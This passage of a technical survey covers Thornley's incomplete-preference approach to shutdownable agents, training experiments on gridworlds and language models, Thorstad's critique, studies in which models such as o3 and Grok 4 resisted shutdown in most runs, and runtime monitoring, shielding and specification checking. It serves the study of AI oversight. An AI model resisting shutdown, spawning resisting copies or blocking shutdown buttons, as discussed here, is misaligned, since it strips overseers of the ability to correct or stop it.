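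Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Lacking a preference differs from considering the two equally good, because an agent that considered them equally good would choose whichever one came with an extra paperclip. Thornley's agent would still choose at random, so its preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom, and no utility function on histories can represent them. Thornley makes the preferences incomplete deliberately, because the theorems that predict resistance to shutdown assume complete preferences.

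Thornley argues that such an agent won't choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because real choices are between lotteries. A competent agent never assigns zero probability to a possible trajectory length, since no later evidence could raise that probability. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities.

Thornley adds a condition, which he calls Neutrality, that he expects competent agents to meet. An agent without preferences between trajectory lengths would not give up anything it values to make some lengths more likely. Similarly, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. The table gives his example of an agent that cares only about paperclips.

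| Choice | Paperclips if shut down at step 2 | Paperclips if shut down at step 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices within each column, finds that resisting yields one fewer paperclip in both, and allows shutdown. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists when some way of allowing shutdown is better for at least one length and no worse for any other. He expects this condition to hold almost always, since resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could put towards its goal.

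He discusses several exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down. It might also create other agents that resist shutdown. He thinks the easiest way for it to create agents would be to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too.

In a third exception, resisting successfully is evidence that the agent is powerful, so the agent expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and survives to step 3. Resisting is then better in one column and worse in the other, and Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent chooses. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put few resources into resisting and be very unlikely to succeed.

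Neutrality also doesn't settle whether to make long-term investments, so Thornley derives a stronger rule from further conditions. Under this rule, the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user either $1 now or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 over the two lengths, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

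Investing is sensible if early shutdown has a 1% probability, as in Thornley's example. But the agent would also invest at 99%, when investing earns 3 cents on average and taking the dollar earns $1. A designer can train the agent to give some lengths more weight, but those weights can't then change with the risk of shutdown. The same rule also favours resisting in the third exception, by 10 to 4, so Thornley's defence there relies on the agent having a way to resist that takes few resources and doesn't work.

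### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train such agents in small gridworlds. The agent collects coins until the run ends after a set number of steps, but it can extend the run by walking over a button. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight with the button, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only in the longer run.

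The agent plays the same grid many times without being able to tell one run from another. In run i, a coin of value c gives a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is 0.9, N is how often the agent has already chosen the current run's length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. If the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once, its reward in the fifth run is multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by about 1.11 for a short one. The best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

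Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness as the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. They measure neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice and 1 if it chooses each half the time. After 131,072 runs, agents with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and nearly always pressed the button.

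Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks and language models. In October 2026 they replaced their first language-model results, which had partly depended on the order of the options. In the updated paper, the game-playing networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality in unfamiliar gridworlds, compared with 0 after ordinary training. They scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the two ordinary training methods.

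The team also trained four language models on questions about when to be shut down and how well to do a task. Neutrality on new tasks rose to between 0.65 and 0.88, and usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. In a harder test, the models could make later shutdown more likely, but their work would be worse. In one question, this choice lowered the score from 3 to 1 for an early shutdown and from 9 to 7 for a late one, but raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would never choose this. The table shows how often the models did, including in a second test where the expected gain was small.

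| Model | Ordinary training | New training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The change is in the direction that Thornley's theory predicts, and general randomness doesn't explain it well. The models still accepted offers to influence shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their work without their giving anything up. But in the main test, all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers. Either they still have some preferences between different lengths, or they don't meet the conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet.

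### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that this kind of training imposes a "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose a short run contains one coin and a long run contains 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every available coin gets a perfect usefulness score. But it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Adding coins to the long run increases this loss without limit.

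He compares such an agent to somebody who refuses to pay taxes because they would be richer without paying, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection about paying $10 to protect a car from vandals. Refusing to pay is a mistake because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. The neutral agent has no similar preference for a longer run.

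This reply is a defense of the agent's consistency, but the user may still want the agent to run longer. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that its measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and leaves experiments on ordinary usefulness to future work. The loss to the user should be smaller where operators decide how long an agent runs, since the agent then doesn't need to extend its own run.

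Thorstad also questions whether the tax is necessary. In 2024 Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about this difference once somebody had asked it to shut down. He compares it to his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to interfering with the button. Thorstad thinks this matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to ignore urgent requests, which would have to be argued for separately.

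Experiments don't settle the matter. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested three models and eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of the resistance, and notes that nothing serious was at stake in the task.

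*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recorded runs of AI agents and lets each agent check a signature on the request, so doubt about who sent it can't explain a refusal.

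## Checking an agent against a goal over histories

An experimenter who sends an agent a shutdown request can see whether it complies in that run. Checking an agent against a goal over whole histories involves three separate questions:

- Validation: does the specification express what the designer meant?
- Verification: does the agent's policy satisfy the specification?
- Monitoring: can an observer detect a violation while the agent runs?

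An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a mail robot that is certain to satisfy "F mail and F office" passes verification, but it may visit the office first, which isn't what the designer meant.

### Monitoring a run

A monitor is a program that reads the labels of a run as they occur and reports whether the run meets the specification. The truth of an LTL formula depends on an infinite history, but a monitor only ever has a finite beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts, which Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, defines as follows:

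- Satisfied: every infinite continuation of the history so far makes the formula true.
- Violated: every infinite continuation makes it false.
- Not yet known: some continuations make it true and others make it false.

To build a monitor, a program translates the formula and its negation into Büchi automata and finds which states in each have an accepting continuation. During the run, the monitor tracks which states each automaton could be in. If the formula's automaton has no accepting continuation left, the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton has none left, the verdict is "satisfied".

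Suppose the mail robot makes its 12-step delivery and then walks four squares from the office into the server room. The table compares the formula that bans the server room forever with the "until" version, which bans it only up to the delivery.

| Step | Label | Server room banned forever | Server room banned until delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {mail} | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 12 | {office} | Not yet known | Satisfied |
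| 16 | {server} | Violated | Satisfied |

Any breach of "never" shows up in a finite record, but a failure of "eventually" doesn't, because the robot might still succeed after the record ends. If the robot shuffles between two squares forever, the verdict stays at "not yet known" however long the observer waits. With a deadline, the monitor can detect failure. If the robot must deliver within 20 steps and doesn't, the monitor reports a violation by step 20. A monitor with a map could report it sooner, because a robot that is still in its starting corner without mail after ten steps can't deliver before step 22.

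For some goals, a monitor can never reach a verdict. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

Gaps in the record can make it impossible to confirm that an agent met its goal. If a camera fails for one step, the robot may have been in the server room at that moment. Seeing the robot there later would still prove a violation, but nothing can now prove that it always stayed out. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases, including "unknown, but it will never be satisfied" from the monitor's point of view.

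When several robots work independently, the order of their actions in a log may be partly accidental. Leucker constructs monitors that give the same verdict for every order the system allows. Nesting "until" operators more deeply can make these monitors grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### Verifying a policy with a model

A monitor checks one run, while a model checker covers every run that a model of the environment allows. A probabilistic model checker computes the probability that a policy satisfies the formula. It uses the same product of MDP and automaton as a planner, but the policy determines the action in each product state. With no actions left to choose, the checker can compute the probability of reaching an accepting end component by solving linear equations.

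Suppose the robot's route passes the open door of the server room. At each step by the door, it moves on with probability 0.90, stays where it is with probability 0.08, and slips into the room with probability 0.02. The probability x that it gets past without entering satisfies x = 0.90 + 0.08x, so x is about 97.8%. Over 100 trips past the door, the probability that it never enters the room is about 11%.

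These figures are exact for the model but may be wrong for the actual building. If the real probabilities are 0.88 for moving on and 0.04 for slipping, the robot has only about a 1.2% chance of making 100 trips safely.

A shield prevents violations instead of calculating how likely they are. It is a program that blocks any action of the agent that could lead to a violation. For a prohibition, a designer can compute a shield in three steps:

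1. Start with all the product states in which the agent hasn't yet broken the rule.
2. Remove every state in which each available action has some chance of leaving the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions certain to keep the agent inside the set. If the mail robot's moves always succeed, the shield blocks four moves, one from each square next to the server room. If the floor is slippery and any move may carry the robot one square too far, the shield must also block moves straight towards the room from two squares away.

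Such a shield lets the robot stand still forever, so it can't enforce "eventually". If moves are reliable, it can enforce a deadline by blocking any move that would leave too few steps for the delivery. If every action carries a small risk, step 2 removes every state. Designers may then have to settle for a shield that blocks only actions whose risk exceeds some limit.

Model checking and shielding both assume that the model includes every possible transition, that the program knows the current state, and that the labels are correct. Model checking also needs accurate probabilities, as do shields with a risk limit. A strict shield needs only the list of possible transitions, but omitting even one, such as entry through a second door to the server room, can make it fail. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, emphasise that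 model accuracy, computational difficulty and the kind of guarantee depend on one another. A more detailed model may be closer to reality but have too many states to check.

Without a model, a designer has to rely on tests. If the robot completes 300 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1% per run, since a higher rate would produce 300 straight successes less than 5% of the time. But this result applies only to the conditions tested, and only to goals for which a finished run shows whether the robot succeeded.

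### Whether a formula matches the intent

Verification is of little use if the formula is wrong. A formula can be true merely because its condition is never met, which computer scientists call vacuous satisfaction. "Whenever somebody requests mail, the robot eventually delivers it" is true if nobody makes a request, perhaps because the robot has disconnected the bell. The same problem affects "if the corridor is always clear, the robot always stays out of the server room". If somebody blocks the corridor for even a moment, the condition is false and the formula no longer restricts the robot.

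A designer can test for this by replacing part of the formula with "false" and checking the policy again. If the policy still satisfies "whenever somebody requests mail, false", then no request ever occurs, and the robot meets the original formula without having to deliver anything.

People also write formulas that don't mean what they intended. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Students got 47% of their translations from English into LTL wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong. Translating LTL into English was easier, with error rates of 23% to 24% for students and 15% for researchers.

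The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For instance, someone who wants the robot to stay still for good once an alarm sounds might write G(if alarm then still). This lets the robot move again as soon as the alarm stops. The correct formula is G(if alarm then G still). In one group of 57 students, about half read "x until y" as true even if y never happens. Under that reading, the mail robot would never have to deliver anything.

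Judging a finished specification is hard too. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people on signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to LTL's operators. Participants saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

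Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. Presenting the specification as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants tended to approve specifications, and when one allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Those who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

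*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which 55 people had only two possible answers, valid and invalid. They scored 65% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who had to draw example trajectories to support each answer scored 66%, or 67% if a program also checked their drawings. Those who drew nothing scored 62%, but these differences weren't significant. Professionals with practice at this kind of checking might do better than the participants in either study, but the games were much simpler than most real robot tasks.

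Examples may help more if a program chooses them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called pick that starts with several candidate formulas and finds histories on which they disagree. The user accepts or rejects each history without having to read a formula. For "exactly one pill", the candidates might include the correct (not pill) U (pill and X G(not pill)) and the incorrect F(pill and X G(not pill)). A history with exactly two pills satisfies only the second formula, which allows earlier pills as long as there is a last one. Rejecting this history counts against the second formula.

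With pick, people who weren't expected to know LTL chose the correct formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote correct formulas for the same problems 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because pick's users chose from three to nine candidates that always included a correct one. The difference in their favor was statistically clear on only one of the three problems, about a light that must be on exactly once.

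Examples can help experts too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses dangerous traffic situations in STL, describes a tool that generates examples to show what a formula means. Its authors have backgrounds in logic and still found the tool useful for correcting their own formulas.

### Machines and labels from AI models

Language models can now write specifications from ordinary instructions. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a task description, chooses a vocabulary of events and writes a reward machine. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then serves as the labelling function. The experiments used one model, Gemma 4 31B, for both jobs.

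The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six machines were malformed. When the language model received the expert's vocabulary, all 120 were correct. These results depended on the model splitting each task into independent parts. When it had to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed every time on three of the four robot-arm tasks. The instructions, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", were also unusually explicit, so the results don't show how well a model would interpret a vague request.

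Labelling was less reliable. The vision-language model's labels were 99.6% accurate in a simple grid world but 85.7% accurate in images of a robot arm with a drawer and a window. Its labels for "the window is fully open" were only 59% accurate. Always answering "no" would have been 64% accurate, because the window was fully open in 36% of the images.

Parac and colleagues measured how much damage rare labelling errors do in a task where the agent had to visit six objects in a required order of colours. They introduced the errors by flipping correct labels at random. One version of the agent treated every label as correct. The other kept a probability for each machine state and used background knowledge to discount implausible labels. For example, every object had both a colour and a shape, so a label of "red" with no shape was probably a mistake.

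| Labels flipped | Runs with a wrong machine state, labels taken at face value | Success, labels taken at face value | Success, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

In the hardest robot-arm task, the agent had to close the drawer and window and then lock both. It succeeded 53% of the time with the vision-language model's labels and 97% with correct ones. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same imperfect labels, so the effect of labelling errors also depends on how the agent learns. In all these tests, the agents trained with machines that experts had written, so the experiments don't measure how often the whole process from instruction to behaviour would succeed.

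Label errors affect monitors too. A verdict of "violated" is final, so one false label can cause a permanent false alarm. If a monitor wrongly reads "server" in 0.5% of steps, independently, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% in a 12-step run and over 99% in a 1,000-step run.

### Inferring the goal from comparisons

Instead of writing a specification, a designer can show people pairs of recorded trajectories, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to their answers. If a recording stops before the task is over, people's choices may depend on what they expect to happen next as well as on what they want. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three assumptions about how people score such recordings:

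- The partial return is the sum of the rewards in the recording.
- The cumulative advantage adds up how each action compares with the best one available.
- The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V(s), the future reward that the person expects from the final state s.

For example, suppose a robot stands on the second square of a seven-square corridor. Reaching the treasure on the seventh square adds 10 to its score, and each step subtracts 1. In recording A, the robot moves one square left, and in recording B it moves two squares right. Some people know that the left end is a dead end, while others wrongly believe that the robot can leave there and reappear on the right.

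| Recording | Partial return | Bootstrapped return, "dead end" | Bootstrapped return, "reappears on the right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one square left | −1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| B: two squares right | −2 | −2 + 7 = 5 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

Both groups want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but the first prefers B and the second prefers A. A learner that assumes people judge by partial return can explain a preference for B only by inferring that the squares on the right are valuable in themselves. A learner that uses the cumulative advantage accounts for people's beliefs but assumes they are correct. If somebody with the mistaken belief chooses A, a learner given the real layout will infer that something on the left is valuable. With the bootstrapped return, the learner estimates the rewards and V separately, so the mistake affects V and not the rewards.

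Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The person's preferences over endless trajectories must fit a Markov reward. The person must also compare recordings by imagining how each would continue, and in that imagined future the starting state must not affect the long-run share of time spent in each state. Any reward and V that together fit all the person's comparisons then give the right reward for endless trajectories. This is possible partly because two recordings that end in the same state have the same V, so only the rewards along the way can explain a preference between them.

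Goals over histories don't automatically meet these assumptions. The one-pill goal, for instance, meets the first only if the state includes a note of whether the patient has had the pill. Adding such notes can break the second assumption. Once the mail robot's note is set to "delivered" or "failed", it may never change, and the long-run future then depends on which note the robot has.

Finite recordings also make some goals impossible to tell apart. If no recording lasts longer than 1,000 steps, people's choices can't show whether they want the robot to stay out of the server room forever or only for the first 1,000 steps.
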